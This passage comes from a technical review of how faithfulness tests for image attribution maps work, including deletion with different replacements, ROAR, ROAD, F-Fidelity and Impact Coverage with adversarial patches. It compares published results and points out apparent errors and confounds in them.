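$$x^*=\arg\min_x \lVert h(x)\rVert^2,$$

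while giving $x$ the same average mix of spatial frequencies as the dataset. At $h(x)=0$, the class scores depend only on constants in the last layer, so the image carries no evidence from the network's point of view.

This replacement removed more information for a given amount of unfamiliarity, but the search may not find the best image, and pieces of $x^*$ pasted into a photograph can still create artificial edges. Each network also gets a different replacement, which makes scores harder to compare between networks.

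### A breast MRI case

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the replacement matters for a medical classifier, a transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They calculated deletion scores, where lower is better, on 116 test scans with four kinds of removal: black, white, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the selected patches.

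| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine gradients with the weights a transformer uses to pass information between patches.

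Grad-CAM beat random removal by only 0.008 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random with black patches. The "black" value was far below any real intensity in the test scans, so even a few black patches probably disrupted the network regardless of their position.

In Poolpol and colleagues' tests, the choice of replacement changed how far the methods were from random much more than it changed their order. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under all four kinds of removal and were never more than 0.010 apart. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. Picard and colleagues found larger changes in order, but they compared more methods and more varied replacements.

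The MRI study also shows why a test should compare maps of the same kind. Some attention-based methods give one map for all classes, whereas Grad-CAM explains a particular class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its deletion score with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, which put it behind two purely attention-based methods that scored 0.407 and 0.413. Class information may therefore account for much of Grad-CAM's lead, although the averaged version also treated negative gradients differently. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Faithfulness can still be tested on such a model, but it's unclear whether the ranking would be the same for a stronger one.

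### Retraining on altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which makes the altered images familiar by training on them. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use one attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
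3. Train new networks on each altered dataset, starting from random weights.
4. Measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way, and average it over five training runs.
5. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

A good method should make accuracy fall quickly, because the new networks have to manage without the most useful pixels.

Hooker and colleagues ran the test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averaged signed gradients in this test, didn't beat random removal. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, did far better than random removal on all three datasets.

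Other researchers ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing the pixels chosen by DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, and that Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM was among the best and that Integrated Gradients was weak.

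Grad-CAM may do well partly because its maps are smooth. Neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, so removing scattered pixels leaves the same evidence in the pixels around them, while removing a whole area does not. The 2021 paper tested this idea by smoothing the maps of its own method, and the method then performed about as well as Grad-CAM.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. The 2019 comparison tested eight methods at five levels of pixel removal, with three runs each, which meant training 120 networks. It left out ImageNet for this reason.

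### A retrained network is a different network

A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the network that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's results reflect which features are important in the dataset more than which are important to that network. Lin's thesis raised a similar objection to retraining.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because the pixels may have been useless or other pixels may have carried the same information. For example, the original network could rely entirely on a heron's beak, and the map could mark exactly the beak, yet the retrained network could learn to recognise herons by their legs. ROAR would then score a correct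 map badly.

Hooker and colleagues illustrated the problem with artificial data. They created 16 features, of which only four contained information about the answer, and deliberately ranked those four as least important. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they started removing the other 12, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence for retraining.

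But the original model probably did use those 12 features. All 16 shared a large random disturbance, so even features that carried no information about the answer could help the model subtract it. Suppose there are just two features, $x_1=z/10+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, where $\eta$ is the disturbance and the answer is whether $z$ is positive. A model that uses the sign of $x_1-x_2$ is always right. Setting $x_2$ to its average of zero leaves $z/10+\eta$, whose sign is right only about 53% of the time if $z$ and $\eta$ are independent standard normal variables. So this model needs $x_2$, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about $z$. In the full example, a retrained model could cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly measured what information remained in the data, but the test without retraining came closer to measuring what the original model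 used.

### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They imagine a network that has to classify pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, but if the tester then covers the object in grey, a retrained network can classify the picture from the position of the grey area.

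In a simple example, each picture is a row of four pixels, three black and one white, and its class is "left" or "right" depending on which half contains the white pixel. A perfect method marks the white pixel, while a random method marks any of the four with equal probability. The tester removes the marked pixel from each picture and trains a new network.

If the replacement is grey, the perfect method leaves a grey pixel where the white one was. The new network learns that grey on the left means "left" and gets every picture right. It also gets every picture right with the random method, because if the white pixel isn't visible, the grey one must be covering it. The two methods would therefore get the same ROAR score.

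Now suppose the tester fills the gap with the average of the neighbouring pixels. The perfect method removes the white pixel, which leaves all four pixels black, so the new network can only guess and is right half the time. The random method leaves the white pixel in place in three quarters of the pictures, and the network can still classify those correctly. It guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is $0.75+0.25\times0.5=87.5\%$. The perfect method now clearly does better, because it lowers accuracy further.

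Rong and colleagues describe the effect with mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered picture, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is the information available to the retrained network. On the right, the first term is the information in the picture once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of the mask's information that the altered picture doesn't reveal. For the perfect method in the four-pixel example, filling the removed pixels with grey gives $0+1-0=1$ bit, enough to identify the class, while filling them from their neighbours gives $0+1-1=0$ bits.

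The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The leak also helps explain why rankings depend on the order of removal. A mask that reveals the class raises accuracy in either order, which hurts a method's score when the most important pixels are removed first and improves it when the least important are. With a fixed replacement colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four variants in the first case and best in the second.

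Their solution is ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\sum_{\text{direct}}x+\tfrac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x.$$

If a removed pixel's neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect filled pixels by checking whether they are exact averages of their neighbours.

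Rong and colleagues compared how different tests ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests ranked the methods identically, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
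| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the rankings, ROAD leaves it out. ROAD took 33 seconds to test one method, whereas ROAR took 3,903. It also tests the original network, which deals with the objection that retraining tests a different one.

The new filling changed how the methods ranked. Among the four variants of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came first, ordinary Integrated Gradients second, and the squared and VarGrad versions last. Methods like these last two did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, although those used larger photographs.

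ROAD also has limits. Neighbour averages preserve the colours around a gap, and filling a large area with them produces a smear that may still be unfamiliar to the network. The two orders of removal still give somewhat different results. Agreement between tests is useful evidence, but the tests could share an error.

### Negative scores in ROAR and a proposed repair

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) identifies another source of distortion. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the chosen class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes the most negative ones last, even though they may contain a lot of information.

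Part of the object itself can get a negative score. In the first section's example, the classifier gave the heron photograph scores of 4 for heron, 3 for crane and 0.5 for boat, which made the probability of "heron" 72%. Suppose that removing the legs would change these scores to 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which would raise the probability to 84%. The legs then add 0.5 to the heron score but 1.5 to the crane score, so they lower the probability of "heron". A method that explains this probability should therefore give the legs a negative score.

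Removing pixels can then make long legs a perfect clue to the class. Imagine 300 photographs each of herons, cranes and boats, with long legs visible in 180 of the heron photographs and 270 of the crane photographs. At first, a photograph with visible long legs has a 40% chance of showing a heron. The tester removes the legs from the crane photographs, where they have positive scores, but leaves them in the heron photographs, where their scores are negative. Every photograph with visible long legs now shows a heron, and a retrained network can exploit this.

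The sign problem may also explain Hooker and colleagues' results. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best, produce no negative scores. Squaring the basic methods' scores, without any averaging, was enough to make those methods do slightly better than random removal instead of worse.

One fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues had also tried this, but found that it barely distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to distinguish them better only because the comparison mixed methods that give signed scores with methods that give unsigned ones.

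The table shows accuracy in percent after replacing 90% of the pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL-10 contains photographs somewhat larger than those in CIFAR-10.

| Test | Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
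| Keep and retrain (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Integrated Gradients went from worse than random to first place on all three datasets, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between runs.

To save time and stay closer to the original network, Cai and colleagues also replaced full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights. Their cheapest version adjusts only the last layer, using 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds, and is about 100 times faster. They combined it with a second test that removes pixels by the size of their scores, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area is better. On ImageNet, they tested ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer:

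| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The last method adds noise to the images along Integrated Gradients' path. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did barely better than random on Swin-T, possibly because opposing effects cancel along its straight path. For example, for $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference, the two inputs are equal at every step, so both gradients are zero and both inputs score zero, even though changing either input alone would change the output.

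The repair fixes the sign problem, but the new ranking is open to doubt. Cai and colleagues judge their test partly by whether Integrated Gradients does best, as they expect from theory, so the test can't independently support that theory. They also remove pixels using the same reference that Integrated Gradients uses for its scores, which may favour it. They defend this choice by arguing that a score has meaning only relative to its reference.

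Mask shapes could also be inflating the results. High accuracy now counts in a method's favour, so a mask that reveals the class improves the method's score. On CIFAR-10, the highest-ranked tenth of pixels under Integrated Gradients gave 83.9% accuracy and the lowest-ranked tenth gave 79.5%, both far above the 63.3% for a random tenth. Negative scores could explain the 79.5%, but masks that reveal the class could raise both figures. Adjusting only the last layer makes it harder for the network to learn from mask shapes, but doesn't rule it out.

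### Training once on random gaps

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to avoid both unfamiliar images and masks that reveal the class in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune the network once on images with random gaps, then use it to test every attribution method. Because the gaps don't depend on any explanation, the network can't learn about the classes from their shapes. A related measure, the in-domain single deletion score, uses models trained on images with one patch deleted.

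The test must then stay within the amount of damage the network has learned to handle. If training removed at most a fraction $\beta$ of an image's $N$ pixels, and a method marks $s$ pixels, the tester removes a random fraction

$$\alpha=\min\left(\alpha_0,\frac{\beta N}{s}\right)$$

of the marked pixels, where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the tester would otherwise choose. For example, if training removed up to 10% of the image and a method marks 20%, the tester can remove at most half of the marked pixels at a time.

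To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made an explanation method's maps progressively worse by adding random changes, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. The check works only if the original maps were faithful enough for random changes to make them worse.

F-Fidelity takes much less computation than ROAR because it needs only one round of fine-tuning for all methods. But fine-tuning still changes the network somewhat, so the model being tested isn't exactly the one the maps explain. The limit on removal can also make a large region seem less important than it is. If a method correctly marks a whole heron and the tester removes only a random half of its pixels, the rest may be enough to recognise the bird.

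Researchers can also use several of these tests together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced another variant of Integrated Gradients in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They evaluated it with ordinary removal, retraining, a test designed to limit leakage, and a localisation test that removes no pixels.

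## Impact Coverage on images with adversarial patches

To measure Impact Coverage, the tester adds an adversarial patch to the photograph instead of removing pixels, so the test needs no replacement values. The patch causes the classifier to make a wrong decision. The explanation method then marks a region to explain that decision, and the score measures how closely the region matches the patch.

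### What the patch reveals

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the search for a patch $\delta$ as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\Bigl[\sum_{j} L\bigl(x_j\oplus A\delta,\ t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The $x_j$ are training photographs, $A$ is a random rotation and shift, $\oplus$ pastes the patch over the photograph, and the loss $L$ is large when the network gives the target class $t$ a low probability. Because of the random shifts, a tester can paste the finished patch anywhere and expect it to fool the network fairly often.

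The patched photograph differs from the original only inside the patch's outline, so something there must have caused the new decision. That doesn't show which of the patch's pixels the network needed, or how much the rest of the photograph contributed. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a patch changes the decision from "television" to "monitor". A television looks much like a monitor, so a faithful explanation of "monitor" could mark the television as well as the patch. A patch also hides whatever is underneath it, so a "boat" patch over the heron's head adds evidence for "boat" and removes evidence for "heron". The changed decision doesn't show which effect mattered more.

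Pintor and colleagues point out that patched images are unlike natural ones. This is less of a problem here than in deletion tests, because the attribution method has to explain the network's response to the patched image itself. But a method that finds a small, powerful pattern may be worse at explaining an ordinary photograph, where the evidence is spread over a whole animal.

### Two versions of the score

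Lin and colleagues compare the patch with the region the method marks. They score each image by intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and average the scores across images. An image's score can't exceed the area of the smaller region divided by the area of the larger one. If the patch is 60 by 60 pixels and a method marks only 360 pixels, it can't score above 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies inside the patch.

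Gevaert and colleagues make the two areas equal. If the patch covers $k$ pixels, they take the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of the map. When a fraction $h$ of these lies inside the patch, the two areas share $hk$ pixels and together cover $2k-hk$, so the score is

$$\frac{h}{2-h}.$$

| Share of top pixels inside the patch | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
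| 90% | 0.82 |

This version doesn't let the tester choose a cut-off, but it can give a low score to a method that finds a small decisive part of the patch. Suppose only 360 of the patch's 3,600 pixels matter, and a method ranks exactly those first. It still has to mark another 3,240 pixels. If those are all outside the patch, the score is 360 divided by 6,840, or 0.05. In Lin and colleagues' version, the same method could mark only the 360 pixels and score 0.1.

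The software library for Gevaert and colleagues' study, attribench, makes square patches that cover about 10% of the image by default, or 70 by 70 pixels on a 224 by 224 photograph. A random map would put about a tenth of its top pixels in such a patch and score about 0.05, which is a useful lower reference point.

The code in attribench also specifies some details that the formula omits. It pastes a patch at a random position and counts the attack as successful if the network now chooses the patch's target class, provided that this was neither the original decision nor the correct class. If the attack fails, the code tries another patch and position, up to about 50 times. It then explains the target class of the last patch it tried. Images on which every attempt failed stay in the average, although the patch did not cause the decision that the method is supposed to explain. A tester should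 exclude these images or at least report how many there were.

If a method returns separate scores for red, green and blue, the code ranks all the colour values separately, which can lower the method's Impact Coverage. Suppose a method gives its highest scores to the red values of all 3,600 patch pixels and its next-highest to 7,200 scattered values elsewhere. Its Impact Coverage is then 3,600 divided by 18,000, or 0.2. Averaging the three colours first, as Gevaert and colleagues do in their definition of a pixel's score, could raise it to 1. This is more likely to affect fine maps than coarse ones, which usually give all three colours the same value.

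### Lin and colleagues' patch experiment

Lin and colleagues used the same four methods, ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs as in their test on natural images. They optimised patches against this network, pasted them in at random positions and angles, and varied the patch scale from 0.3 to 0.7. They scored the methods only on images where the network switched to the patch's target class, but don't report how many such images there were at each scale.

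The average coverage was low for every method except GSInquire:

| Patch scale | LIME | SHAP | Expected Gradients | GSInquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64% | 3.53% | 2.57% | 13.90% |
| 0.4 | 1.53% | 3.33% | 2.31% | 19.24% |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 3.08% | 2.09% | 20.02% |
| 0.6 | 0.37% | 3.04% | 1.88% | 19.09% |
| 0.7 | 0.41% | 2.87% | 1.80% | 17.29% |

SHAP beat Expected Gradients at every scale, the reverse of their order on natural images. GSInquire scored far higher than both, with 19% at scale 0.6 and 17% at scale 0.7, but a method that marked every pixel of every image would have scored higher still. Its score would equal the patch's share of the image. Lin and colleagues don't say whether "scale" means a share of the image's width or of its area. Even on the reading that makes the patches smallest, where they are round and their diameter is 0.6 or 0.7 times the image's width, marking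 everything would score 28% or 38%.

SHAP and Expected Gradients may have scored low because they missed the patch or because they marked small regions inside it. If each method had marked a region of constant size that always lay inside the patch, its coverage would have fallen by more than half between scales 0.3 and 0.7, because the patch grew. SHAP's coverage fell by about a fifth and Expected Gradients' by 30%, so either their regions grew with the patch or a good part of them lay outside the smaller patches. A region covering 3% of the image and placed at random would score between 2% and 3% at all these scales, so coverage alone can't show that either method did better than chance.

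Lin and colleagues also removed the marked regions and calculated both Impact Scores. The table gives the ordinary score followed by the strict one, as the paper prints them:

| Patch scale | LIME | SHAP | Expected Gradients | GSInquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.70% / 9.80% | 40.41% / 41.32% | 36.00% / 36.80% | 66.90% / 68.00% |
| 0.4 | 9.90% / 10.00% | 36.73% / 37.54% | 35.00% / 35.40% | 64.50% / 65.80% |
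| 0.5 | 8.70% / 8.80% | 36.28% / 36.62% | 39.20% / 39.40% | 66.90% / 67.80% |
| 0.6 | 10.50% / 10.60% | 38.20% / 38.78% | 39.00% / 39.40% | 67.20% / 67.90% |
| 0.7 | 10.80% / 10.80% | 43.16% / 43.61% | 42.80% / 43.20% | 68.90% / 69.70% |

The ordinary score should never be lower than the strict one, but here it is lower in 19 of the 20 pairs and equal in the other. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the columns, although a different error is possible. Another oddity is that SHAP's percentages use both decimal places, while all 30 figures for the other methods end in zero. The researchers may have rounded SHAP's results differently or calculated them on a different number of images.

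Swapping the columns would hardly change the conclusions, because the two scores never differ by more than 1.3 percentage points. On natural images, most of GSInquire's lead came from halved confidence, and its small lead in changed decisions could be due to chance. With patches, it led the next-best method by 26 to 28 points on either score, and nearly all of that lead came from changed decisions. The patch results are much better evidence that GSInquire's regions contained something the network relied on, but they don't show that the regions were precise, because their sizes are unknown here too.

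### Gevaert and colleagues' comparison

Gevaert and colleagues used Impact Coverage as one of 14 measures in a much broader study. Their eight datasets range from small grey images to photographs:

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | MNIST, FashionMNIST | A small convolutional network |
| 32 by 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | ResNet-20 |
| 224 by 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | ResNet-18 |

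Gevaert and colleagues took 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. They could calculate Impact Coverage only for the three datasets of larger images, because a patch needs enough pixels to work. The paper's text gives the number of attribution methods as 14, but its overview lists 17. The preprint had 14, and the published version added XRAI, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM.

Their other measures include deletion and insertion in both orders, the minimal-subset tests and the check that randomises a network's weights. They also used several measures that assess more than a map's top pixels. Sensitivity-n removes random sets of $n$ pixels and calculates the correlation between the sum of their scores and the fall in the model's output:

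$$\mathrm{Sens}_n=r\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr),$$

where $r$ is the correlation over 100 random sets $S$ and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the pixels in $S$. A hundred sets are a tiny sample when there are 50,176 pixels to choose from, so the researchers added a version that removes whole superpixels. Its results varied much less between repeated runs on the larger images. Infidelity generalises the idea to other changes, such as adding noise, and measures the squared error between the predicted and actual effect. Max-Sensitivity is different in kind, since it measures how much a map changes when the image changes very slightly.

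On each measure, Gevaert and colleagues compared every method with a map of random numbers. They used a paired t-test, corrected for the number of methods, and reported the average difference divided by its standard deviation. They rescaled these effect sizes so that the best method on each measure got 1. The charts therefore show which methods did better than random maps and how they ranked, but not what share of a patch any method marked. The public data include the results, the patches and the trained networks.

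### Results across the datasets

The methods' rankings changed from one dataset to another. On MNIST, most methods beat random maps on nearly every measure. On FashionMNIST, whose images are the same size, the Grad-CAM family, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did clearly worse than the rest.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three sets of larger images, two groups of methods emerged. The Grad-CAM family, XRAI, KernelSHAP and LIME produce coarse maps, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients produce fine-grained ones. Each group beat the other on some measures.

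Even closely related methods ranked differently across datasets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, the less compute-intensive method it builds on, on 60% to 80% of images for most measures. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images. Results of the weight-randomisation check also depended on the dataset. XRAI's developers had reported that it passed, but had tested it only on MNIST. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed that result but found that XRAI failed on other datasets. Score-CAM, which its developers had checked only by eye, also produced similar maps before and after randomisation on many datasets.

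Gevaert and colleagues found that most measures correlated weakly with each other. Different replacement values for the same measure gave more similar results, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between average colour, blur and noise for deletion on ImageNet. This is compatible with Picard and colleagues' finding that the replacement can reorder the methods, because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images and then averaged the correlations over methods. A high value means that a method tends to do well on the same images under both replacements, but the order of the methods can still change.

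The researchers recommend that developers test methods on their own data instead of relying on a general ranking. In a worked example for ImageNet, they selected measures in a pilot on 64 images, discarded methods that failed the randomisation check, and compared the rest on 256 images. KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM differed significantly on few measures, and neither did better on all of those, so the researchers kept Grad-CAM because it needed less computation. DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM each did better on several measures, so the researchers concluded that a developer might show users both maps, or only Grad-CAM's if computation is limited.

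### Why coverage and deletion disagree

On Impact Coverage, coarse methods tended to beat fine ones on all three sets of larger images. According to the preprint, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did significantly better than the other methods. The results were nearly reversed on deletion and the minimal-subset deletion test, where fine methods did better.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from treating every pixel of the patch as equally important. If the network responds to only a few of them, a fine-grained map may mark those few correctly and still get a low coverage score. Deleting the same pixels would immediately disrupt the patch, so the map would get a good deletion score. They did not test this hypothesis. A test could restore the original photograph piece by piece inside the patch's outline until the wrong decision disappears. If restoring a small part were usually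 enough, the whole outline would be a poor reference for fine-grained maps.

Patch size may matter too. A patch of 70 by 70 pixels is a little over two cells wide on Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid, so a bright blob in the right place can cover much of it. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels would fill less than a tenth of one cell, and the blob's brightest pixels could easily miss it. The advantage of coarse maps might shrink or disappear with small patches.

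Impact Coverage also ranked the methods unusually consistently from image to image. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Impact Coverage had the highest values of any measure of correctness. This makes it a statistically efficient test, since a few images are enough to establish an order. It says little about whether the order is right, because a measure that simply rewarded compact blobs would also give much the same ranking on every image.

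### The conflicting results for LIME

LIME came last in Lin and colleagues' experiment, with coverage of at most 1.5%, but was in the group that did well in Gevaert and colleagues' study. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since Gevaert and colleagues name only Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP as clear leaders. In their study, LIME could have been the weakest of the coarse methods and still have beaten most fine ones.

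Region size may help explain LIME's coverage scores. Gevaert and colleagues required LIME to mark as many pixels as the patch covered. In Lin and colleagues' test, LIME would have scored very low if they had kept only one or two small superpixels. But size alone doesn't easily explain the Impact Scores. Removing LIME's regions changed the decision on 35% of natural images but only about 10% of patched ones, while SHAP's results were similar in both experiments. Unless LIME's regions were much smaller on patched images, they must often have missed the parts of the patch that affected the decision.

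LIME's procedure could produce such misses. A patch with strongly contrasting colours may break into many superpixels, and LIME hides about half of all superpixels in each altered copy. If a patch consists of ten superpixels and works only when all of them are visible, it stays intact in only about one copy in 1,024. With 1,000 copies, the patch would rarely be intact, so LIME's scores would be mostly noise. The problem would be worse for larger patches, and Lin and colleagues' patches were probably larger than Gevaert and colleagues' in most of their tests. KernelSHAP is less vulnerable if its sample includes enough masks that leave nearly everything visible, which it weights most heavily.

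This explanation fits the results better than region size alone, but nobody has tested it. The two studies also used different networks, and Lin and colleagues don't report their LIME settings. Someone could narrow down the cause by running LIME on the same patched images with several superpixel sizes and numbers of copies, marking the same number of pixels each time. Until then, neither study supports a general conclusion about how well LIME finds patches.

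### Detecting contrast instead of the cause

Adversarial patches usually have sharp edges and strongly contrasting colours. Gevaert and colleagues warn that a method could therefore score well by marking busy, high-contrast areas, without reflecting anything about the model. An edge detector might do the same. Gevaert and colleagues mention edge detectors as a possible baseline but compared the methods only with random maps, so their results can't rule out this problem.

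One check is to explain two classes for the same patched image. If a "boat" patch has fooled the network, the explanation for "boat" should mark the patch, while the explanation for "heron" should give it little or no positive score. An edge detector would mark the patch for both classes. Another check is to paste in a similar-looking pattern that doesn't change the decision. A method that marks this pattern as strongly as the patch is probably responding to its appearance.

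Patches that people can barely see would make the test harder to pass by accident, since contrast is unlikely to be why a method marks them. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack with such patches and measures the share of attacked images on which the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lies outside the patch. Attackers want the map to miss the patch, because some defences then have more trouble finding it, but the same images could be used to test explanation methods.

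### How a patch's effect depends on its position

Testers usually choose the patch's position at random, but a patch can work in one place and fail in another. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) mapped how a patch's effect varies with its position, using a dataset called PatchMap. They pasted patches at 12,544 positions on each photograph, in a grid with points two pixels apart, and recorded ResNet-50's decision and confidence each time. According to the paper's journal version, the dataset covers 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two patches and three patch sizes, or about 150 million placements.

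The two patches come from Pintor and colleagues' set of ten. One targets "plate" and the other "electric guitar". The table shows the share of correctly classified photographs on which the patch caused an error in at least one position, and the share on which it did so in a random position:

| Patch size | Plate, some position | Plate, random position | Guitar, some position | Guitar, random position |
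|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 pixels | 84% | 39% | 94% | 32% |
| 25 by 25 pixels | 79% | 19% | 82% | 19% |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 69% | Not reported | 71% | Not reported |

A patch of only 10 by 10 pixels changed the decision in at least one position on about 70% of photographs. A patch that size covers 0.2% of the image (the paper mistakenly says 2%). However, the researchers made thousands of attempts per photograph, which made at least one success much more likely. They also chose the two patches, a guitar and a plate, because these had done best in a trial on 50 images. The large guitar patch did better in the most favourable 40% or so of positions, and the plate patch did better in the rest.

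The paper's confidence figures are less reliable. The large plate patch lowers confidence by an average of 0.62 at the worst position on each photograph, but by 0.63 at random positions in another table. These figures can't both be true of the same photographs, so the researchers must have used different sets of images or made a mistake.

PatchMap counts any change of decision as a success, whereas Impact Coverage requires the patch's target class. The difference matters because Pintor and colleagues optimised these patches against three other networks. They found that the patches reached the target class less often on networks outside that group, even when they still caused errors. Some of PatchMap's successes may come from covering an important part of the object. Kimhi and colleagues report no results for a plain grey square, which would have shown how often covering alone changed the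 decision.

Still, the results show that whether a patch changes the model's decision depends on what it covers and what surrounds it. An attribution method may therefore be right to assign some importance to the rest of the photograph.

The position of the patch can also inflate coverage scores. Kimhi and colleagues found that most of the positions with the greatest effect were on the object, often on a distinctive part such as a dog's head, although large parts of the object were not especially vulnerable. Testers who keep only successful attacks, or retry until one succeeds, are therefore likely to have more patches on the object than random placement would give. A method that always marks the object will then overlap some of the patches even if it doesn't respond to them.

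Suppose the heron fills 30% of a 224 by 224 photograph and a 70 by 70 pixel patch lies entirely on it. A method that ignores the patch and picks its top 4,900 pixels at random from the heron would place about 1,600 of them inside the patch. Its score would be about 0.19, nearly four times that of a random map over the whole photograph. Testers can correct for this by comparing each method with random pixels on the object, or with the method's own map of the photograph without the patch.

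## Tests with planted triggers and other known causes

A planted trigger works because the tester trained the network to respond to it, whereas an adversarial patch exploits weaknesses that a trained network already has. The tester can therefore choose the trigger's shape, colour, texture, size and position, and can check that it works before testing any explanations. The drawback is that the network is no longer an ordinary one.

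To stamp a trigger $\Delta$ on a photograph $x$, the tester uses a mask $M$ that is 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere:

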